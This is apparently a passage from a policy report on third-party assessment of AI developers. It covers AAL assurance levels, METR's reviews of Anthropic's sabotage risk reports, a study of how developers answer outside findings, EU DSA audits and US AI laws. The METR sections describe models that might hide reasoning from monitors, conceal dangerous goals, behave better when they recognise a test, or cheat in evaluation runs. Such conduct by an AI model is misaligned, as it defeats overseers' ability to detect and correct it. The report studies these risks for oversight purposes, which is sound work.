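This pilot was a real advance on a 2024 demonstration that used GPT-2, by then a very old model, and five sample questions. But it still falls far short of a high assurance level. MINT Research reports that the assessors could not inspect all of Google's code, and that Google's own services verified that the enclave was running the approved code. A sceptic would therefore have to trust Google for part of the verification. The model also fitted on a single chip, while the most capable models need many. The enclave added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

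Google DeepMind (2026) calls the model "frontier class", but it was the fastest and cheapest in a family of models more than a year old. It would probably not count as frontier AI under Brundage and colleagues' definition. AVERI gave Google the results in confidence and published no safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how the model performed.

### Is a high level good news?

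Customers could mistake "high assurance" for praise of the developer, and a developer with an AAL-3 report would be glad to let them. Brundage and colleagues' report format puts the level and the conclusions under separate headings, which would keep a careful reader from making this mistake.

Readers are more likely to mistake the level for a grade if developers fix problems before publication, as the proposal allows, because most AAL-3 reports may then be favorable. These readers would be partly right, since a company that opens its records to outsiders for several years probably has less to hide than one that refuses. Auditors can reduce the confusion by always quoting the level with the verdict, as in "Safeguards inadequate (AAL-3)." This also makes it harder for a developer to advertise the level while leaving out a poor verdict.

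### One number for several things

Each level combines how long the auditor worked, how much they could see and how well their methods would stand up to deception. The auditor's independence also rises with the level, and at AAL-3 the developer may no longer pay for the audit. So far these have not all risen together, though they might in a planned audit.

AVERI's pilot used secure hardware of the kind that Brundage and colleagues envisage for AAL-4, but it covered only one small model and included no review of the company. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is also hard to assign a level to. According to MINT Research, its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the AI agents had communicated. Their access to internal records was unusually close but brief, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour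 had arisen during training. An overall level for either project would have to match its weakest feature, which would hide what was valuable about it, or average its features, which would hide the gaps.

Apollo Research has proposed sorting assessments by access alone. Apollo argues that a model may start scheming partway through training and then learn to hide it, so tests of the finished model could miss the problem. MINT Research describes the proposal's three kinds of access: to unfinished versions of the model, to the training data, and to records of how the developer responded to warning signs. The AAL scheme has no natural place for an assessor with all three, who would know far more about one training run than an AAL-2 auditor would but might know nothing about the company's security.

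The boundaries between levels are also unclear. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 access as "black-box", meaning that the auditor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. But they also include the model's written reasoning and the probabilities behind its answers in AAL-1 access, which they classify in an appendix as "gray-box", the kind of access they assign to AAL-2. Two auditors with the same access could therefore claim different levels. The researchers call the levels preliminary sketches and want a future oversight body to define them more rigorously. Until then, assessors should state the time, access and exclusions beside the level, and readers should give those details more weight than the number.

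### Buying the lowest level

A developer that wants to call itself audited has good reason to choose AAL-1. It costs perhaps half as much as AAL-2, or less, takes less time, exposes fewer secrets and is less likely to uncover anything embarrassing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims for AI systems still depend on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. In September 2026, leading developers signed a White House document that, according to NPR, includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A developer could fulfill a pledge worded that way with a three-week examination of one product.

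Brundage and colleagues argue that the depth of an audit should match the risk, so a low level isn't a fault in itself, and that even AAL-1 provides better evidence than a company's own word. Governments could require a particular level before buying AI services for health or defence, and the researchers warn against protecting companies from lawsuits in return for shallow audits by unqualified people. Brundage also expects pressure from customers and insurers, The Decoder reports. All of this could work, but only if buyers know enough to ask for a particular level. If they ask only whether a developer has had an audit, the developer has no reason to pay for more than AAL-1.

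Calling AAL-1 work an "audit" makes this worse. An accountant who gives limited assurance on a company's accounts calls the work a review and reserves "audit" for a deeper examination. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under some standards elsewhere, but they use the word anyway, as a starting point for a young field. It would be better to call AAL-1 a review. A developer could then truthfully advertise an "independent audit" only after an examination that relied mainly on evidence other than its own statements.

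### Larkfield's assurance level

The review of Larkfield was roughly AAL-1, although an AAL-1 auditor would also have tested the model. The assessor could write:

"We offer limited assurance, based on six weeks of reviewing documents and interviewing people, without model testing. Larkfield released one model before a required safeguard test was finished, and it only partly kept three other commitments. Nothing came to our attention to suggest that it broke the remaining 16."

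A higher assurance level would not make the early release any more certain. The last sentence is much weaker than it sounds, because the only evidence for 4 of the 16 commitments is Larkfield's own word. The assurance level applies to the review as a whole, so the assessor still needs to state separately how confident it is about those 4.

Readers can also learn little from the findings about Larkfield beyond the system whose records the assessor read. Employees might be using a more capable research model that never went through the same checks, and an assessor who relied on the files Larkfield provided could not have discovered it.

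An AAL-2 audit might cost twice as much or more, but the auditor could inspect samples of the logs, repeat some of Larkfield's tests and compare its decisions with its written policies. That would provide better evidence on the 4 doubtful commitments, and might show that staff had ignored some of the 12 that looked sound in the documents. The second audit could therefore lower Larkfield's score, even though it provides a higher level of assurance.

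## What do recommendations add to a verdict, and can they replace one?

A developer can know that it failed an audit and how thorough the audit was, but still not know what to fix. In the advisory format, the assessor lists recommended changes in order of importance and lets the developer decide whether to make them. Nuclear peer reviewers and drug advisory committees also give nonbinding advice.

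The most detailed public examples in AI are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, published in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. In each one, METR says whether it agrees with Anthropic's conclusion, then sets out its objections and suggests improvements, but it doesn't give the company a grade.

### How METR reviews a risk report

METR picks out the main claims in the developer's report and asks three questions about each. Does the report present its evidence clearly, with no gaps that the developer could easily fill? Does the reasoning support the claim? And does METR believe the claim, given evidence from any source? It answers the first two with labels such as "sufficient", and the third with "agree", "mostly agree" or "uncertain".

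METR also sorts its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but does not overturn the conclusion. A critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion. METR did not call any issue critical in these three reviews.

These grade-like labels apply to the argument in a document, so a company with dangerous models could earn "sufficient" throughout for a clear, well-reasoned report that admitted the danger.

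### Agreement with reservations

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with one review by its own staff and one by METR.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the risk report's unredacted text, a draft of the internal review, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that no training had quietly reduced a dangerous ability. METR planned to check the answers by interviewing employees who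 had not seen them, but completed only one interview before publishing.

One assumption concerned the model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of bad intent. A model penalised during training for writing down suspicious thoughts may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

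METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims behind it, which were that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR thought a model might conceal a bad goal out of something like habit, without needing to reason about it in writing, in which case Anthropic's tests could miss it. METR's eight recommendations included keeping better records of incidents, testing whether a model can tell an evaluation from real use, and filtering discussions of scheming out of the training data.

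METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic showed METR five passages it had redacted from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

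METR's two major objections were that Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial tests and behave better in them, and that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against 5 for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

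### Agreement despite inadequate evidence

METR went further in May. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with this conclusion but calls the evidence for it inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote in its summary that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's report to go on.

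Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% and someone who thought it was 0.1% would both have chosen it.

Even so, three of the 16 at first thought a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of them had never directly answered the question. It also worried that the follow-up conversations, and a survey table whose heading mentioned capabilities "we don't expect to see", might have nudged employees towards reassuring answers.

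METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting employees write in any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording and other early signs of progress, such as the company's spending on different inputs to AI research.

METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. This objection has since become more pressing. In a separate November 2026 study, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

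METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions in all three reviews, but in May it also found that Anthropic had not made its case. A reader who saw only the "agree" answers would miss that finding. An assessor should say separately, and equally prominently, whether the risk is very low and whether the developer has shown that it is. The second answer matters more for the next model, which will not have months of public use behind it when the developer decides whether to release it.

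### What Anthropic changed

METR shared its objections with Anthropic before publishing, and Anthropic revised its reports. This table counts the issues in METR's reviews before and after the revisions:

| Review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| March 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
| May 2026 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor (after changes METR expected) |

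Anthropic clearly listened to METR's recommendations, but most of them called for corrections to a document. In May, for example, METR expected the company to correct its summary of the survey and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. These changes make the report more accurate without making a model safer. The clearest sign of a change in practice came in 2025, when METR proposed avoiding unnecessary training pressure on the models' written reasoning and noted that Anthropic had suggested steps in this direction for future models.

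A better document can also lead to a more favorable verdict. In its updated *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that models trained with Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals. The models had not changed in the three weeks between the two drafts. METR published both versions of the review, so readers can see how the argument improved. If an assessor published only the second version, the developer's first attempt would look better than it was.

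METR's appendices list the issues it removed in 2026, but not which recommendations Anthropic took or refused. In March, for example, METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. Readers of the reviews cannot tell whether Anthropic did this.

### How often do developers respond in public?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard University's Belfer Center in November 2026, is a much broader study of what developers do with outside findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues at the centre collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports date from March 2023 to August 2026 and contain 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models.

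The researchers narrowed these to 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of those, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each one. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it to the finding.

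They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% probably overstates the share of problems that developers did not address. A developer that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, counts as not having responded. Developers sometimes have good reason to keep quiet, since describing a new safeguard in detail can help people get around it. Problems fixed before the evaluator published may not be in the sample at all. Findings from August 2026 were only about three months old when the study appeared. An adverse finding also doesn't necessarily include advice.

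But the result would be reassuring only if quiet fixes were very common. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154, that would still leave 77 of the 179 findings, or 43%, without a fix. Evaluators who aren't told about a fix also don't know whether there is anything to retest. The researchers conclude that formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up, like those in industries such as food, drugs and finance, could make companies respond more consistently.

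### Why give advice?

One reason is that assessors have few settled standards for passing or failing a developer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) still describes standards in the field as "emerging". No standard specifies how many employees a developer must survey before it can rule out a dangerous ability, so METR could not have failed Anthropic for asking 16, but it could explain why 16 was too few and what would be better. If other developers take the same advice, it may become a standard.

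Developers may also disclose problems more openly when a release does not depend on the assessor's verdict. Anthropic privately told METR that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 would probably score lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried about errors in the other experiments.

However, Anthropic had other reasons to feel safe, because METR was bound by a nondisclosure agreement and, in the 2026 reviews, Anthropic could veto publication altogether. METR wrote that it wanted to limit the company's control to redactions in future. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have since received access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to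 limited redactions. Anthropic gave METR more access after giving up the veto, so its openness does not seem to have depended on the veto.

The best argument for recommendations is that they can lead a developer to fix a problem before anyone gets hurt. METR's *Featured Research* page lists a work on OpenAI's methodology for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. A developer cannot recall a model like that, so a verdict after the release would only record a weakness in its tests. An assessor who finds one needs to point it out before the release.

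### When the developer ignores the advice

A developer can publish an assessor's review and change nothing, or avoid the advice by not asking for it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that under Anthropic's policy the company will only "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its power to request a review of the August 2026 report.

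An "adopt or explain" rule is a partial remedy. It requires the developer to respond publicly to each recommendation and either adopt it by a certain date or give reasons for refusing. British listed companies have long followed a similar rule for their corporate governance code, and EU law places a comparable duty on the largest online platforms after an audit.

The rule allows for the fact that assessors are sometimes wrong. METR withdrew or downgraded several of its objections in March after Anthropic gave it more information. A developer that had to adopt every recommendation would sometimes waste effort or make a safeguard worse because an assessor had misunderstood how the safeguard worked.

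Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave an explanation of this kind in November, although he was defending redactions, not refusing advice. Anthropic had removed details from METR's study of its research speed, which limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. His explanation lets readers see what Anthropic weighed, even if they think it removed too much.

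Not every explanation will be that informative. A developer could answer each item with "we take safety seriously and will consider this", or accept a recommendation and then fail to carry it out. The assessor should therefore publish its own view of each explanation and later check whether the developer did what it promised. If an explanation contains secrets, the assessor can read the full version in private and tell the public whether it found the reasons convincing. These steps don't force a developer to act, which only a regulator, a customer or the developer's own board can do.

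### When the list is too long

METR listed 23 issues in the first version of its March review, followed by nine recommendations. It ranked the issues by severity but did not rank the recommendations. The proposal to expand monitoring comes second to last, after several suggestions for further research. A busy executive could act on the first few recommendations and think the company had responded well.

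An assessor should rank recommendations by how much harm each could prevent. Severity labels like METR's don't provide this ranking, because they depend on whether an issue threatens the report's conclusion. METR wrote in May that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information and might then have called some issues critical. In that case, the survey would have received a more severe label without being any worse. Several significant issues can also add up, as small doubts do in a long safety case.

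Each important recommendation also needs a deadline and a description of the evidence that would show it is complete. For developers that release new models every few months, "before the next release" is often a better deadline than a date, because the risk changes when a new model is released. Counts of adopted recommendations should be reported with the recommendations' ranking by importance. Otherwise, a developer could adopt nine easy recommendations, refuse the most important one and advertise a 90% adoption rate.

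### When assessors judge their own advice

If Anthropic rewrites its survey as METR suggested, METR may later have to judge a survey it partly designed. It might be too lenient, or overlook flaws it missed the first time. Accountants call this a self-review threat, and their ethics rules restrict the advice auditors can give to companies they audit.

The accountants' problem is worse because they can also profit from giving advice. METR does not have that incentive because, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it free access to models. But an unpaid adviser can still be attached to its own ideas, and METR's staff now have office space at the company they assess.

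Banning advice would be a poor solution, because few people outside the developers understand these systems well enough to give it. An assessor can reduce the problem by recommending a result and leaving the design to the developer. For example, METR would be freer to criticise the next survey if it recommended that employees be able to report a chance below 1% than if it wrote the questions itself. A different assessor should check whether the most important fixes worked. That costs more and requires a second organisation with similar access, so it is realistic only for a few fixes.

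### Larkfield's recommendations

Larkfield's assessor could give the company this list:

| Rank | Recommendation | Deadline | Evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete the safeguard test if it is still unfinished, and restrict the released model if the safeguard fails | Two weeks | Dated test results and a record of any restriction |
| 2 | Give the testing team a veto over release dates | Before the next release | The team's signed approval for that release |
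| 3 | Keep records for the 4 commitments that only a written statement supports | Three months | Records that an assessor can sample |
| 4 | Meet in full the 3 commitments that Larkfield partly kept | Six months | Documents and interviews for each one |

This is the first format that gives Larkfield's staff actions they could take right away. The list is ordered by possible harm, so the first item concerns a model already in use, and the second is meant to prevent the next early release.

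Suppose Larkfield adopts the first, third and fourth recommendations but refuses the second. It explains that its chief executive must remain responsible for releases, and promises that she will approve none without written proof that every required test is complete. That might work as well as a veto, and the assessor can check it at the next release. Without the explanation, "Larkfield adopted three of our four recommendations" would sound better than it should, because the one it refused was the one meant to prevent a repeat.

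The list is much less useful to a customer. The table doesn't show that Larkfield broke its promise, or that it kept 12 other commitments with good evidence. Giving the testing team a veto would be sensible advice even for a company that had never released a model early, so a customer could mistake fixes needed after a breach for suggestions to a company that had complied. The assessor should therefore begin with the verdict: Larkfield did not comply with its framework, because it released a model before a required safeguard test was finished.

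## What do regulators and developers do with each kind of rating?

An assessor's findings have consequences only if a law, a contract or the developer's own policy attaches some. The fullest record of such consequences comes from a field other than AI. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on illegal content and other online harms, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. These companies have published two rounds of audits and part of a third, so outsiders can see what happened after auditors gave good and bad opinions.

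### How a platform gets its opinion

A DSA auditor must reach a separate conclusion on each of the platform's obligations. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the conclusion is "positive" if the platform complied and "negative" if it did not. It is "positive with comments" if the platform complied but the auditor comments on the platform's own benchmarks or recommends improvements that would not change the conclusion. Each conclusion needs reasonable assurance, which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. An auditor who can't reach that level must explain why.

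The auditor then combines the conclusions into an overall opinion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If no conclusion is negative but at least one has comments, the overall opinion is "positive with comments".

The auditor also recommends improvements, with a timeframe, for obligations on which the conclusion was not fully positive. Article 37(6) of the DSA (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*) gives the platform one month to set out how it will carry out the recommendations. If it rejects any, it must give its reasons and describe what it has done instead. The audit report goes to the Commission and the national regulator. The platform must also publish the report (Holznagel, 2025, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*), although it may redact sensitive information.

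A negative opinion does not automatically lead to a fine. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but it has to establish the breach itself. The Commission's regulation describes audits as one of several sources regulators can use.

### Nearly every platform fails

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG is itself one of the auditors, so it isn't a neutral judge of their work, but its counts are useful:

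| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |

In 2025, more than four in five services failed overall, although auditors reached a negative conclusion on only 6% of obligations. Most of this gap is due to the weakest-link rule, under which one negative conclusion fails the whole service. If each obligation had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, a service with 30 obligations would have about a 16% chance of avoiding one (0.94^30 ≈ 0.16).

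The overall opinion therefore gives the Commission little help in deciding whom to investigate. A platform whose only fault was slow notices to users gets the same "negative" as one that failed on a dozen obligations. Slow or incomplete notices are the most common failure. Auditors reached a negative conclusion in 43% of the 2025 reports on Article 16(5), which requires platforms to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it. The conclusions on single obligations are much more informative. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act audits* notes that Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first round, and KPMG found that it had the highest share of negative conclusions in the second.

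Even a simple rule for combining conclusions can produce odd results. Under the regulation, a negative overall opinion requires at least one negative conclusion. According to KPMG, X (formerly Twitter) received no negative conclusion on any obligation in 2025, but its auditor still gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many open investigations into the company. X's auditor seems to have applied a rule of its own. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram also had to deal with open investigations, and they gave no overall opinion.

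### How X lost its negative conclusions

KPMG describes the fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% as steady improvement. Platforms probably did fix some problems, but the share would also fall if auditors became more lenient or stopped reaching conclusions on the hardest obligations, since the percentages appear to exclude obligations without a conclusion.

X's first auditor was FTI Consulting. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to, for example, public health or fundamental rights. FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation algorithms, moderation, advertising and use of data affected these risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but never gave it to FTI.

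X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, saying that the Commission was still investigating, that the law was unclear, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. This explanation satisfied its duty to give reasons. The following year X hired a different auditor, BDO, which withheld its conclusions on every obligation under investigation. The negative conclusions disappeared from the second round without any evidence that X had fixed the problems. The DSA does not forbid changing auditors, and Albert points out that other EU rules require companies to rotate them.

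BDO was following guidance from an association of large audit firms. The reasoning is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects firms also worry about legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, EY skipped 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook for this reason, though it wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel finds nothing in the law that permits auditors to skip provisions this way, and argues that audits matter most where a regulator already suspects a breach.

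FTI showed that an auditor can report its findings while an investigation is open. Auditors are right to be less sure of a conclusion when they know that contrary evidence may exist, but they could still report what they found and add a confidence statement. This would give the Commission more information than leaving the conclusion blank.

### The platform's own benchmarks

An auditor needs definitions to judge whether a platform acted "promptly" or "without undue delay". Holznagel found that EY mostly copied the wording of the law into its criteria for Facebook and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as handling them within 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting illegal content as seven or more infringements in a year, after which it blocked the user's content for 24 hours. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner,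 EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law.

A positive conclusion reached this way means only that Facebook met its own interpretation of its duties. The same problem arises when an assessor checks an AI developer against a framework the developer wrote. The Commission's regulation only partly addresses this problem, because an auditor who finds that a platform met a weak benchmark can criticise the benchmark, but the result is still "positive with comments". Holznagel argues that the law requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA itself, which they can't do without interpreting it. His reading is more convincing, since otherwise a platform could improve its results by relaxing its definitions. The reports at least make those definitions public, so regulators and researchers can challenge them.

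Regulators can reduce the problem by publishing their own benchmarks. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on protecting children online. By the third round, most companies were comparing their child-protection processes with these guidelines, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would push people towards less safe sites and risk adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

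FTI had a clearer external standard to cite and reached a clear verdict. Pornhub still didn't change its policy, because the audit rules didn't require it to.

### From an opinion to a penalty

By January 2026, auditors had issued 35 negative overall opinions across the two rounds. Over roughly the same period, KPMG counts 58 formal requests for information from the Commission and 15 investigations. Three of those investigations had ended, two with binding promises from the company and one with a €120 million fine, which the Commission imposed on X in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules. Albert notes that such fines rest on the Commission's own legal findings, although audits can provide background.

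The comparison shows that a negative audit opinion is a poor predictor of a penalty. It doesn't prove that the Commission ignores audits, since investigations take years and many of the failures were minor.

The Commission is using an audit more forcefully with Temu, an online marketplace that had not published its first yearly audit report when KPMG made its count. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products. In October, according to Fakti.bg's *EC*, a Bulgarian news report, the Commission accepted Temu's plan to remedy some of its violations. Temu has four months to carry out the plan, and an independent external auditor must check that it does. The Commission will then decide whether the measures reduce the risk to consumers.

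### What AI laws require of assessors

So far, laws on advanced AI require much less of outside assessors. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The developer includes the evaluators' test results in a report to the EU's AI Office. The evaluators don't have to give an opinion on whether the developer complied, so there is no equivalent of the DSA's "negative", and a worrying result does not by itself stop a release.

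In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to undergo annual audits by independent assessors, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Lawfare reports that he shared the aim of preventing catastrophes but thought the bill was too sweeping and out of step with the pace of the technology.

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, dropped the earlier bill's audit requirement. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they approach the use of outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum for that use. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million. SB 53 therefore legally binds developers to their own frameworks without requiring anyone outside the company to check whether they comply.

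*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state will be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This is plausible for commitments that a developer can break without leaving a public trace. The law may also discourage voluntary reviews. If a developer hires an assessor who finds that it did not comply with its framework, the developer has paid for evidence that the state could use against it. Its lawyers might prefer a list of recommendations, which can be written without stating that the developer broke a commitment.

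Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more favourable to SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement it. They describe the law as a way to collect evidence when policymakers know too little to write detailed rules. Developers have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices but gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. The report presents SB 53 as a first step and calls for California to build up its capacity for evaluation and assessment. This is a fair defence of collecting evidence before writing detailed rules, but verification depends on assessors whom the law does not yet require developers to admit.

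California added two laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Lawmakers amended both bills before passing them, so the early drafts show the ideas behind the laws but not the final duties. As first introduced, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol in a public state register and given people a way to report misconduct by them. The first version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would make a certificate far more valuable to developers than one with no legal effect, and give them a stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier.

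Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 has also inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's law by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. NPR reported in the autumn that no law mandates third-party evaluations of AI developers, which was true of the duties then in force but will no longer be true once the Illinois audits begin. How useful those audits are will depend heavily on what counts as compliance. If developers may define their own benchmarks and auditors decline to question them, the Illinois audits could repeat the problems of the first round of DSA audits.

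At the federal level there is only the White House Accord of September 2026, signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator is voluntary, and a company could keep it without acting on even a terrible assessment. The wording NPR quotes does not specify whether the assessor should give a verdict, a grade or advice, or who should see it.

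### What developers promise

Some developers promised reviews before any law required them. In 2025, Homewood and colleagues reported that Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning reviews of whether they follow their safety frameworks. Under the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy Anthropic adopted in 2026, external review mainly covers the company's risk reports. The reviewer examines whether Anthropic's argument about risk is sound, as METR did, and Anthropic decides what to change.

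In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, partly to verify any agreement to slow down. Under the terms Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

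The first embedded evaluators come from Accenture, a consulting firm that has a separate business relationship with Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement, according to NPR.

The terms Krywko reports cover access and publication but not the form of the findings. METR, whose staff now have similar access at Anthropic, offers an early example of what such an evaluator might publish. In its November study, METR measured the company's research speed and gave its reasons, but did not judge whether Anthropic had kept its commitments. A measurement is the right format for a question about pace. An evaluator that is supposed to confirm a slowdown will eventually need to give a verdict too, and the companies would have to agree beforehand on what counts as slowing down.

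Critics have focused on the redactions. Some redaction is necessary, since a report that explained how to steal a model would make everyone less safe. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, therefore goes too far in saying that a company has "already lost the game in terms of safety" if it reserves the right to hold things back in its first proposal. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, has a stronger objection. She expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial, not technical. "Proprietary" could cover almost anything a developer knows about its own models, including embarrassing facts. An evaluator could limit the damage by stating publicly, for each redaction, whether the missing material would change a reader's conclusion.

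### Holding back a release

A developer can give a bad finding consequences by agreeing in advance to delay certain actions. Homewood and colleagues describe three policies for a developer that fails a compliance review. It could delay nothing, which might suit a first review. It could delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, such as the process for deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous capability. Or it could delay them until it complies in every area. The actions might include training a model, using it inside the company, releasing it to customers or publishing its weights.

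The developer keeps a good deal of control under both of the stricter policies, although they sound automatic. Homewood and colleagues suggest that it could decide where it is noncompliant by selecting the findings it agrees with. To release a model on time, a developer would then only have to dispute the finding. It might also rush out a superficial fix, a risk they acknowledge. A delay rule would be much stronger if someone with no stake in the launch, perhaps a committee of the board, settled disputes and if the assessor confirmed each fix.

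Even the most demanding package that Homewood and colleagues propose calls for a review every 12 months, but developers release new models much more often. A model released seven months after a clean review may have gone through a process that no assessor has seen. Homewood and colleagues also discuss reviews triggered by a planned release or a major incident. Employees tend to follow the rules more carefully while reviewers are around, so these reviews would make them more careful when the risk is highest. Companies would probably resist, because a review tied to a release can delay it.

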